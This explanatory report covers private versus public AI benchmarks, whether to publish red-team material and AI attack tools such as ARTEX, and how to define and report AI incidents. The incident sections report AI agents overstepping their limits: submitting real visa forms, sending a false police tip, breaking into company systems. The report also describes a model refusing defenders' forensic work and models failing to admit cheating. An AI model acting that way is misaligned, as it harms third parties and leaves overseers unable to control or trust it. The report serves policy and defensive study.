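Outsiders can't check a private test for errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and nearly all of them are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the problems as well, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

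Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after FrontierMath was corrected, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The errors therefore did not badly mislead people who had used the test to compare models, but those who had used it to judge how much mathematics AI could do got too low an estimate and had no way to find out. If the test had been public, a mathematician could at least have looked up a problem that every model failed and noticed that the official answer was wrong.

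When a test is kept secret, outsiders also have to trust the steward's other arrangements. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Epoch AI discloses this, but a rival developer can't inspect the problems to judge whether the access gives OpenAI an advantage. A university group with no connection to Epoch AI also can't rerun the private test to confirm a score.

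Public tests can also keep their errors for a long time, though. SWE-bench Verified had been public and in heavy use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. Checking items is slow, expert work, and publishing them allows anyone to do it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. OpenAI needed no special access to audit SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and others can examine the same tasks to check its 30% estimate. Outsiders can't do the same for Epoch AI's 42%. AI agents are also making audits cheaper, which strengthens the case for openness, because a public test can now get many more checks than its makers could pay for.

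Which danger is worse depends on what the test is for. A private test full of errors can still help a developer choose between two models if the errors affect both equally. It is unsuitable for a regulator that wants to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, because errors that lower every score could make a dangerous model look safe. But contamination is also a serious problem for that regulator, particularly on a test of safeguards, where a model that has learned the test may look safer than it is.

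### Part public, part private

Many of these problems get smaller if a steward publishes some of the items and keeps the rest. The two parts can then serve as a check for leakage. If the steward assigns items to them at random, they should be about equally hard, and a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it or been tuned to it. Suppose a model scores 65% on the public part and 50% on the private part. If the whole gap comes from leaked items that the model always solves, the leaked share is

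c = (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

This takes a lot of items. If Northfirth split its 200 tasks in half, the standard error of the 15-point gap would be about 7 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 1 to 29 points. The company could be fairly confident that something had leaked, but it would have little idea how much.

FrontierMath's split is far more lopsided, with only 12 of its 338 problems public. A score on 12 problems can have a standard error of 14 points, so comparing it with the private score would reveal only a very large leak. The public problems are more useful for checking quality. If they had been typical of the original set, about five would have contained errors, and the chance of finding none would have been well under 1%. An outsider who worked through them carefully could have learned that the test had a serious problem, though not which private problems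 to fix. The public problems also let people see how the test works, since Epoch AI publishes logs of models attempting them.

The public items gradually become less useful for measuring new models, and the private part is a smaller test, so its scores are less precise. A score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 private tasks, compared with 3.2 points on 200 tasks. The steward also still has to protect the private items. In October 2026 AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, although Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that they reached no private data.

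Outsiders still have to take the private part of a test on trust unless the steward lets someone independent examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which expert auditors would see confidential material under strict conditions and publish their conclusions, while the criteria stayed protected against gaming. An auditor of a private test could check a random sample of its items and publish the error rate without releasing any questions. A steward could also publish private items when it retires them. Everyone could then check the old scores, but only after people had relied on them.

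## Whether publishing red-team material helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a test mainly harms people who rely on its scores, but publishing red-team material can harm people who have nothing to do with the repository, because a prompt that gets past a safeguard works for anyone who types it in. Suppose Northfirth Ferries sends its chatbot 200 test messages, 7 of them get it to reveal the staff discount code, and the company publishes those 7. Other companies that bought the same chatbot from Harbourside Software can then use the messages to test their own, but anyone who wants a discount can try them on those chatbots too.

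Security researchers have argued about similar publication decisions since the 1990s. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out which facts should determine these decisions and asked whether conclusions about ordinary software apply to AI. They considered only the effect on security, not other benefits of open research such as scientific progress.

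### The case for keeping it private

The case against publication rests on four premises:

- Attackers do not already have the material.
- They could use it if they had it.
- Defenders cannot fix the weakness before attackers exploit it.
- Sharing the material privately would help defenders as much as publishing it would.

If one of the first three is false, publication probably does little harm. If the fourth is false, secrecy does some harm too.

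The most capable attackers don't depend on published material. A state intelligence service can write its own prompts and tools, and criminals pass material to one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that we should consider all potential attackers, not just the best ones. Publication makes little difference to people who can't use the material or who would have worked it out alone. It matters most to those in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps skilled people who couldn't quite have thought of it themselves, while finished code helps people with very little skill.

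They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned that way, everything would get published, so each should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

AI may be weakening the usual objection to the second premise, that attacks take skill even with instructions. Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation at IBM, recalls in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that less experienced attackers once had to read a write-up carefully, set up a lab and work through their failures. This gave defenders time. He thinks AI models trained on published research are removing that delay. That is one practitioner's opinion, but the FBI has given a similar warning about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses. According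 to Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, the bureau says ARTEX lets people with little technical knowledge run complex attacks on many targets at once. Copying a prompt takes even less skill, though prompts go out of date quickly.

Whether the third premise holds depends on who runs the system. When Harbourside fixes a chatbot on its own servers, all its customers get the fix the same day. But a fix that stops the published attack may not stop a variation on it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software, including programs with flaws that were not yet public. Another attack succeeded in 92 (about 18%) of the 524 intervals they examined in which the original attack no longer worked. Some of these intervals came from unfinished repairs and many were not independent of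 one another, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. The result still suggests that a defender who tests only the reported attack will often stop too early.

Heldt and colleagues also gave three AI systems 209 publicly known vulnerabilities to attack and repair. Two succeeded at more attacks than repairs. The third did slightly better at repairs, but the difference could be due to chance. AI may therefore speed up repairs without giving defenders the advantage.

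The fourth premise holds only if someone knows who the defenders are and can reach them in time. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face switched to a model with public weights. Those safeguards restricted a model rather than attack material, but a list of approved recipients could also block defenders during an emergency.

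However, restricted access has helped some defenders a great deal. Happe and colleagues also report that Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Mozilla was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not opened to the general public. The premise may hold for a large organisation that everyone knows to contact, but not for a ferry company.

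### The case from computer security

A researcher who finds a vulnerability can publish it immediately to force the maker to act ("full disclosure"), or tell the maker first and the public later ("coordinated disclosure"). Happe and colleagues write that practitioners have tended to argue for full disclosure, while software vendors and emergency response teams have preferred coordination. Both sides generally expect the details to come out eventually.

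One argument for publishing red-team material is that attackers often know it already. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this for software, because finding a vulnerability is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

Another argument for publishing, and the one with the most evidence behind it, is that publicity forces companies to fix flaws. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that disclosure by outsiders improved security in various industries and greatly sped up the release of patches. But publicity doesn't help when nobody is able to write a patch.

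Defenders also need tests they can run. Northfirth can't tell from a written description of a flaw whether its own chatbot has it, and it needs to test again after the repair. *AVISE* (2026), which presents an open framework for testing AI security, argues that if people stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. That conclusion assumes that defenders could not share tools privately. Fussell expects them to do so increasingly, in invitation-only groups. He thinks that newcomers will find it harder to learn the trade and that security teams that rely on public research will have to pay for private partnerships.

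Restrictions can also hinder defenders by accident. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added intrusion software to its list of controlled items. Researchers and companies objected that the wording would obstruct routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the participating governments later narrowed it.

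AI researchers took up these arguments in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, an older name for reporting a flaw to a product's maker before making it public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington published code for Grover, a model built to generate fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that both sides borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the facts behind them also held for AI.

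### Where AI may differ

A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the vulnerability completely and reaches users through an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI misuse would be as easy to fix, because it often exploits how people behave. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can easily change. They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

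This argument is about using AI against people. Most red-team prompts attack an AI product, which its operator can change, so the comparison with software is closer than in the telephone case. There may be three other differences, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is that a trained behaviour may be impossible to patch fully. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model trained to refuse one prompt may still comply when someone rewords it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of image classifiers, which people can fool with slightly altered pictures. Researchers have made little progress on this problem in more than a decade. But the paper also describes software and hardware problems that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and flaws in the protocol that directs traffic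 between the internet's networks. For these problems, engineers block the attacks they know about and add further layers of protection.

*XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding assistants, describes one that the researchers reported to GitHub before publishing. Their later tests suggested that this specific attack no longer worked, but they still attributed the problem to a limitation in how such systems are designed. So developers can stop particular attacks, but the general weakness may remain. In this respect, AI systems probably differ from other software only in degree.

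The second possible difference is that one weakness may affect many developers' models. *XOXO* found its weakness in several leading models and widely used assistants, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that failures may transfer between systems. This is plausible, but a list of affected models doesn't show how often attacks transfer. Measuring that would require running the same prompts on many models and counting the successes. Even a high transfer rate would not settle whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, because a private report to one developer leaves the others exposed, while publication reaches all developers and attackers.

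The third difference is the best established. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can keep a copy, and Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can't fix weaknesses in those copies. This has limited importance, though, because people with enough skill can remove the model's safeguards altogether and don't need a prompt to get past them. A published prompt mainly helps people who can't modify a model. It also helps anyone attacking a product that another company has built on the model, although that company can add its own filters.

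### A rule for deciding

On security grounds, red-team material should be published when doing so would prevent more harm than it causes. This comparison should count only fixes that would not happen without publication and attacks by people who would otherwise lack the means.

Suppose K attackers already know about a weakness and each does h dollars of harm a month. The weakness will last T₀ months without publication and T₁ months with it, and publication brings in M new attackers. If the new attackers do as much harm as the old ones, then

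harm prevented = K × h × (T₀ − T₁)

harm added = M × h × T₁.

Publishing a repairable bug can prevent more harm than it causes if it speeds up the fix. Suppose Harbourside's chatbot lets customers claim refunds on other people's tickets, and four fraudsters each use this to steal $5,000 a month. Harbourside has ignored private warnings and would take 12 months to fix the bug, but publicity would get it fixed in one. During that month, 20 more fraudsters would learn of the bug and steal at the same rate. Publication would prevent 4 × $5,000 × 11 = $220,000 of harm and add 20 × $5,000 × 1 = $100,000, so it would be worthwhile. With 44 new fraudsters, the added harm would equal the harm prevented, and publication would no longer be worthwhile.

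The word "only" in the rule matters. If Harbourside would have fixed the bug within a month of a private warning, immediate publication prevents no harm and still adds $100,000 of it, so it is better to warn the company first. Once the bug is fixed, publication adds almost no harm and lets other chatbot makers check their own products for the same mistake.

Another hypothetical case involves prompts that get a model with public weights to write scam messages. Fifty people already misuse the model this way, each causing $2,000 of harm a month, and they will continue for 24 months. Nobody can recall the model, but publishing the prompts would lead some companies that host it to add filters, which would stop 20% of the misuse. Publication would also attract 100 new scammers. It would therefore prevent 20% of the harm the existing scammers would otherwise cause, but add the harm from the 80%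 of the new scammers' misuse that gets past the filters.

A summary could instead give the success rate and the type of scam without the prompts. Suppose the summary gave only two new scammers the idea and led to filters that stopped 10% of the misuse.

| | Refund bug | Scam prompts, full set | Scam prompts, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| New attackers | 20 | 100 | 2 |
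| Effect on the weakness | Lasts 1 month instead of 12 | Filters stop 20% of misuse | Filters stop 10% of misuse |
| Harm prevented | $220,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Harm added | $100,000 | $3,840,000 | $86,400 |

With these numbers, it makes sense to publish the summary but not the full prompt set. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of release in this way, because a paper, its code and an easy-to-use tool help different people.

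The result for the full set depends heavily on the number of new scammers. If most people who want such messages could already get them by removing the model's safeguards, publication might bring in 10 new scammers instead of 100. The added harm would then be $384,000, and the rule would favour publication.

M also depends on how we account for what other researchers might publish. A researcher who expects a rival to publish the same prompts next month might set M close to zero. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the researcher should still count the people who would have learned from the rival, because the rival faces the same choice.

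The average harm per attacker can also be misleading. If one new attacker in a thousand could do enormous damage, that attacker may account for most of the expected harm, and nobody will have good data on how likely that damage is.

### What attackers have done with open tools

The best recent evidence on new attackers comes from programs that use AI to break into ordinary computer systems. It is less informative about prompts that attack AI models themselves.

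ARTEX is the largest case. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI said that some break-ins went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes both criminal and state-linked users:

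- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX.
- A group that Microsoft calls China-aligned used it to try to enter more than 2,250 customer systems after compromising the software company ConnectWise. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that were compromised.
- A Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine.

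Accounts of the ConnectWise attack differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the compromise enabled access to all 2,250 systems, compared with 162 confirmed cases.

Attacks using another open tool, Cairn, show more clearly what the software contributed. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, attackers ran 25 operations with Cairn against at least 19 organisations, and gained access to or took data from 10 of them. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team carried out the attacks. It concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, and that ordinary precautions such as patching still worked.

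The attackers had, however, added a package of attack skills to Cairn that the public version lacks, and one task began with network addresses and passwords that somebody had already collected. The attackers were not beginners and might have managed without Cairn, although probably against fewer targets.

Withdrawing a tool does little once people have copied it. ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, took down the original code on 8 October. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point later found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels, 1,608 of them publicly accessible at the time. On 23 November, more than six weeks after the withdrawal, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for threats, counted more than 4,200 servers running AI attack tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI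 Offensive Framework*, 87% of them were running ARTEX.

Some of those servers belong to legitimate testers, and download counts can include legitimate testers too. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reports more than 10,000 downloads of Villager, an AI penetration-testing tool released in July 2025, but that figure does not show who downloaded the tool or why.

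Pursuing people who abuse a testing tool may work better than withdrawing it. ITPro reports that daily malicious use of Cobalt Strike, an older commercial testing tool, fell by 80% after its maker and Microsoft pursued hackers across more than 200 domains. Some of those hackers may have switched to other tools.

### What these cases cannot show

None of this shows how many attacks would have happened anyway. An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 suggests that some would have. Tom's Hardware reported that the attackers compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream found that the attackers built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two open programs that run AI agents and were not designed for hacking.

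Taiwan confirmed the attack, which one security specialist called "near-autonomous" rather than fully autonomous because people had chosen the targets and assembled the software (SC Media, *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*). A group that can do this doesn't need ARTEX. It is probably above the Goldilocks zone, so its success is weak evidence of whether the seven suspects in South Korea could have managed without a ready-made tool.

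Anthropic's *attack navigator* gives one reason to think that ready-made tools matter. In an espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rated a medium risk. The campaign stood out because the attackers' software let an AI agent link the stages of an attack. If such software is what most attackers lack, publishing a complete attack agent is more dangerous than publishing a list of techniques. Anthropic sells the models, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the software around them, but the Cairn case fits its account.

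The public record also leaves out most of the benefits, because police and security companies report break-ins, while a business that uses ARTEX to find and close a hole in its own network has no reason to announce it. Popular tools can be easier to detect, too. ARTEX produces noisy traffic, and one researcher has released free rules for detecting it, but ARTEX works so fast that defenders still have little time to respond.

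Happe and colleagues argue that AI attack agents favour attackers in the short term, mainly because attacking has become much cheaper than defending. They may well be right, but they infer this from costs rather than measuring it. A good estimate would compare attacks on similar organisations before and after a tool's release, and count the weaknesses defenders found with it.

### How projects decide what to release

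Most researchers who build AI attack agents either publish them or don't discuss the decision. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that presented such agents. Of these, 21 released their code and another 6 printed the attack prompts without the full code. Only 4 said they were withholding the code or limiting access for security reasons, and 23 did not mention availability.

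Happe and Cito found that 31 of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 8 reported a concrete countermeasure. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, but none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer, who could fix the weakness. This weakens the assumption that researchers who refrain from publishing will share their findings privately instead.

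The projects that do explain their decisions have chosen quite different forms of release:

| Project | What it released | Its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *AVISE* | The full testing framework | Defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Users should report the flaws they find to vendors before publishing them. |
| *XOXO* | The attack method, after warning GitHub | GitHub needed time for repairs, and others can't design defences without knowing how the attack works. |
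| Heldt and colleagues | Overall results, without the private test inputs or detailed scoring rules | Some of the flaws were not yet public, so code names conceal the affected software. |
| CyberStrikeAI | Open code until November 2026, then a closed edition for verified companies | Attackers were misusing it, and only security teams should have the most advanced attack technology. |
| ARTEX | Open code until October 2026, then no further public versions | Attackers were misusing it. |

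A delay makes sense for *XOXO* because GitHub could make a specific repair, but it makes less sense for an attack agent. Happe and colleagues point out that an agent is not tied to one vulnerability, so its author has no particular vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. The agent can also become more dangerous after release, when a user connects it to a better model.

Publishing only a summary protects unpatched systems, but outsiders can't check the results, just as they can't check those of a private test. Vetted access lets some outsiders check them, provided that somebody screens applicants and can remove those who abuse it. ThreatBook, which owns CyberStrikeAI, says it can revoke access immediately. It also sells the closed edition, so it has a commercial reason to restrict access as well as its stated safety reasons.

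Vetting helps much less once a tool has been public. ThreatBook removed CyberStrikeAI from GitHub but still had to warn people about copies elsewhere, and Autumn-27 could only stop updating ARTEX. The Grover team instead published its code first, then gave the larger model to researchers who asked for it by email, and released that model to everyone several months later. The team could have stopped at any stage if it had seen serious misuse.

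## What counts as an AI incident and what a report should record

Unlike people who write tests or attack tools, the editor of an incident collection has to decide which real-world events belong in it. That decision depends on a few terms that different professions use differently.

### Hazards, flaws and incidents

Suppose the Northfirth Ferries chatbot that sold 31 tickets for a cancelled crossing did so because it had no access to the list of cancellations.

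- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word whether or not anyone intends harm. The missing access is a hazard from the day the chatbot goes online.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident. This is the security specialists' word, and they usually have an attacker in mind, such as a fraudster who buys tickets for cancelled crossings to claim compensation.
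- A flaw is any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or other use policy, whether or not harm has followed. Researchers who study the reporting of AI problems, such as Longpre and colleagues, use this broader word, which suits people who find a problem without knowing which department it belongs to.
- A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could easily have done so. Safety investigators use it for cases such as a clerk noticing the 31 sales in time and telephoning the passengers before they leave home.
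- An incident is a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Here the passengers reach the quay and find no ship.

The big collections define incidents differently. Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, an "incident" is an event that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard", so the OECD's hazards include near misses. The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Given the clerk's telephone calls, the Northfirth case would therefore be a hazard for the OECD and an incident for AIID. This difference is another reason not to compare AIID's total with that of the OECD's monitor, AIM.

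### When the AI agent is the source

In October 2026 three US agencies added another term, "control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the standards agency, an intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. (The agencies write "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) An event has to meet three conditions:

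- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise limits, stated or implied, that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge.

Harm is not one of the conditions, and the event need not affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies contrast this with the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that put the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system at risk without lawful authority, as well as violations of laws, security policies or acceptable-use policies. An imminent threat of either also counts. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident.

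If a criminal steals Northfirth's customer list, that is a cybersecurity incident. If Northfirth's booking agent is assigned to move passengers between sailings but starts paying them compensation from the company's account, that is a control incident. An agent that breaks into a hotel's computers to find rooms for stranded passengers has caused both kinds of incident.

The distinction affects the repair. After a theft, the security team removes the intruder and fixes the vulnerability, but a control incident has no intruder to remove, and the model may do the same thing the next time somebody gives it a similar task.

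It is harder to decide whether anyone directed the agent. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't count them as control incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* repeats another security company's argument, taken from a sponsored article, that investigators usually don't know at first why an agent acted and have only a log and a list of the accounts and permissions it used. That seems right, so a collection should be able to reclassify an event as the investigation goes on.

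According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part of its revised incident response guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

### Twenty visa applications

A State Department official confirmed in October 2026 that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which cites the Washington Post, calls the applications incomplete and puts both dates in 2026. The department processed none of the applications, and the model did not hack any of the department's systems.

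Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request, so outsiders can't be sure which of its cases is the visa case. It could be either of two, both summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In the other, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page.

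In both versions, nobody told the model to file a real application, and it went beyond the limits of its task. To count as a control incident, the actions must also have been "significant". The agencies have left severity scores for future work and advise companies to set their own criteria, so for now each developer decides whether its own model's behaviour was significant.

This was probably not an incident under the OECD's definition, because it led to none of the harms the definition lists. It might be a hazard, if 20 false applications could plausibly have harmed somebody. A broad reading of AIID's "near harm" could cover it. Whether it was a cybersecurity incident may depend on the website's rules of use, since the department reported no damage to its systems.

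The public disagreement about the case has a similar cause. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic's view that its cases had "minimal real-world impact" and the White House's description of "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic described the outcome and the White House described the act, so both could be right. A definition of an incident based on harm will tend to exclude such cases, while one based on whether the AI broke its limits will tend to include them.

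Definitions based on harm can also exclude much more serious events. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" arguably leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The break-in caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

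Another of Anthropic's cases is harder to classify. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It had been told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, so one could argue that the model did roughly what the testers had asked. However, any tester would arguably take a ban on false witness statements for granted, and the agencies' definition includes implied limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and the site had never forwarded it to them. It was a near miss in the ordinary sense, because detectives who received the tip could have wasted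 time on it or suspected an innocent person.

### Harm without a malfunction

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of Northfirth's finance director, phones a clerk and persuades him to transfer $40,000. The voice generator worked as designed. The OECD would still call this an incident, because its definition covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and AIID would record it too. It isn't a control incident, because the fraudster gave the system its instructions.

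The AI was not the target of an attack either. In his slides for a NIST workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) lists "victim or target" and "deceiver" as separate roles that AI can play in an incident, and notes that the first fits the working definition NIST shares with CISA.

Whether the voice generator has a flaw depends on its maker's policy. If the maker forbids imitating real people without their consent, a safeguard failed and the maker has something to fix. Otherwise, the obvious weakness is at Northfirth, where one telephone call can release $40,000. A record containing only "voice cloning, fraud" doesn't help either company.

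Harm can also build up gradually, without a single event to date. Imagine that Northfirth and a rival both let software set their fares, and that each program adds 1% whenever the other raises its price. After 35 increases, fares are about 42% higher. Neither company told its software to collude, and no single increase would have made the news. The OECD's definition allows for a series of events, several AI systems and indirect harm, so it could include this case. But an ordinary record has one date, one developer and one implicated system, while these increases span a whole winter and involve two programs, neither of which malfunctioned.

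In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and two systems for classifying them. They concluded that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and that editors can't avoid uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm. They recommend designing records to tolerate this uncertainty, as one of the two classification systems does by separating known technical failures from possible ones.

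### Where the records come from

Besides AIID and AIM, there is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent collection that Charlie Pownall started in 2019 and that people maintain by hand. It includes automated systems that may not count as AI, and disputes in which nobody has established any harm. For example, if residents protested against a council's plan to install facial recognition, AIAAIC could list the controversy before the system was in use.

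All three depend heavily on journalists, who can only report incidents they know about. The false murder tip sat in the website's spam for 72 days until Anthropic found it in its own transcripts. If the State Department's dates are right, most of the visa applications went unreported for 14 months. Mitiga's co-founder writes in TechRadar that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. The press mostly learns about cases like these from what the developers choose to publish. Fischer and Presta describe an exception, in which Google told the public about a break-in by its Gemini model only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

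News coverage overrepresents visible harm that somebody wants to complain about, such as a crash or a fake video of a politician, and underrepresents cases such as a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her. Because of late disclosure, the incident count for any recent month is also too low and will grow.

If a collection files ten articles under one incident and all of them repeat the same report, the incident still has only one source. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), for example, consists of one sentence quoted from the New York Times.

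Nobody knows exactly how many incidents the collections miss, but a standard way to estimate it uses the overlap between two collections. If one has 400 incidents, the other has 500, and 200 appear in both, the first contains 40% of the second's incidents. If the two were compiled independently, the first should also contain about 40% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 400/0.4 = 1,000. But collections that draw on the same newspapers are not independent. They overlap more than independent collections would, so the estimate is too low, and it is of little use for counting events that no newspaper covers.

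### What a useful report contains

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework so that governments and collections could describe incidents in the same way. It has 29 criteria in eight groups. The table applies these groups to the visa case.

| Group | What it covers | The visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, dates, sources | 20 applications; 19 in August 2025 or August 2026, one in May 2026 |
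| Harm details | Type and severity of harm, actual or potential | No application processed |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which rights | The State Department; unclear whether the forms used real people's details |
| Economic context | Industry and business function | Government services; a developer's internal test |
| Data and input | What the system learned from or received | Possibly a practice form that failed to load |
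| AI model | Developer, model and version | Anthropic; an unreleased research model or Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Task and output | What the system was doing, and how independently | Filling in and submitting a web form |
| Other information | Anything else that helps, such as the response | Anthropic cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations |

The gaps are in the rows an engineer would need most. To prevent a repeat, another developer would have to know whether the model lost its practice form or misjudged which page was the last. The first problem calls for blocking the real site, and the second for a clearer stopping point. Anthropic says it gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. That is a reasonable excuse, but a fuller version could go to a restricted audience.

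For agents, a good report also needs evidence from outside the model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted common formats, consistent terms, and detailed records of the models, data sources, accounts and outside services involved. Detailed records matter partly because an AI system may behave differently the second time, so investigators often can't reproduce the failure. Lebanon24's account of the agencies' guidance adds tamper-resistant logs and a record of actions that the agent attempted but the system refused. Mitiga's co-founder recommends relying on the log of the system that received the action and treating the agent's own account as a claim. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, which supports his recommendation.

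It would also help to know how often the model had done the same task without trouble, because one bad submission in 20 attempts is a very different problem from one in 20 million.

### Counts and rates

Suppose a collection records 100 incidents in a year in which people use AI systems 10 million times. The next year it records 200 incidents in 40 million uses. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 incidents per million uses to 5.

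Even that calculation assumes that the collection finds the same share of incidents each year. The number it records is

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share recorded.

If the collection caught 10% of incidents in the first year and 20% in the second, the true rate fell by three quarters, from 100 per million uses to 25, even though the number of recorded incidents doubled.

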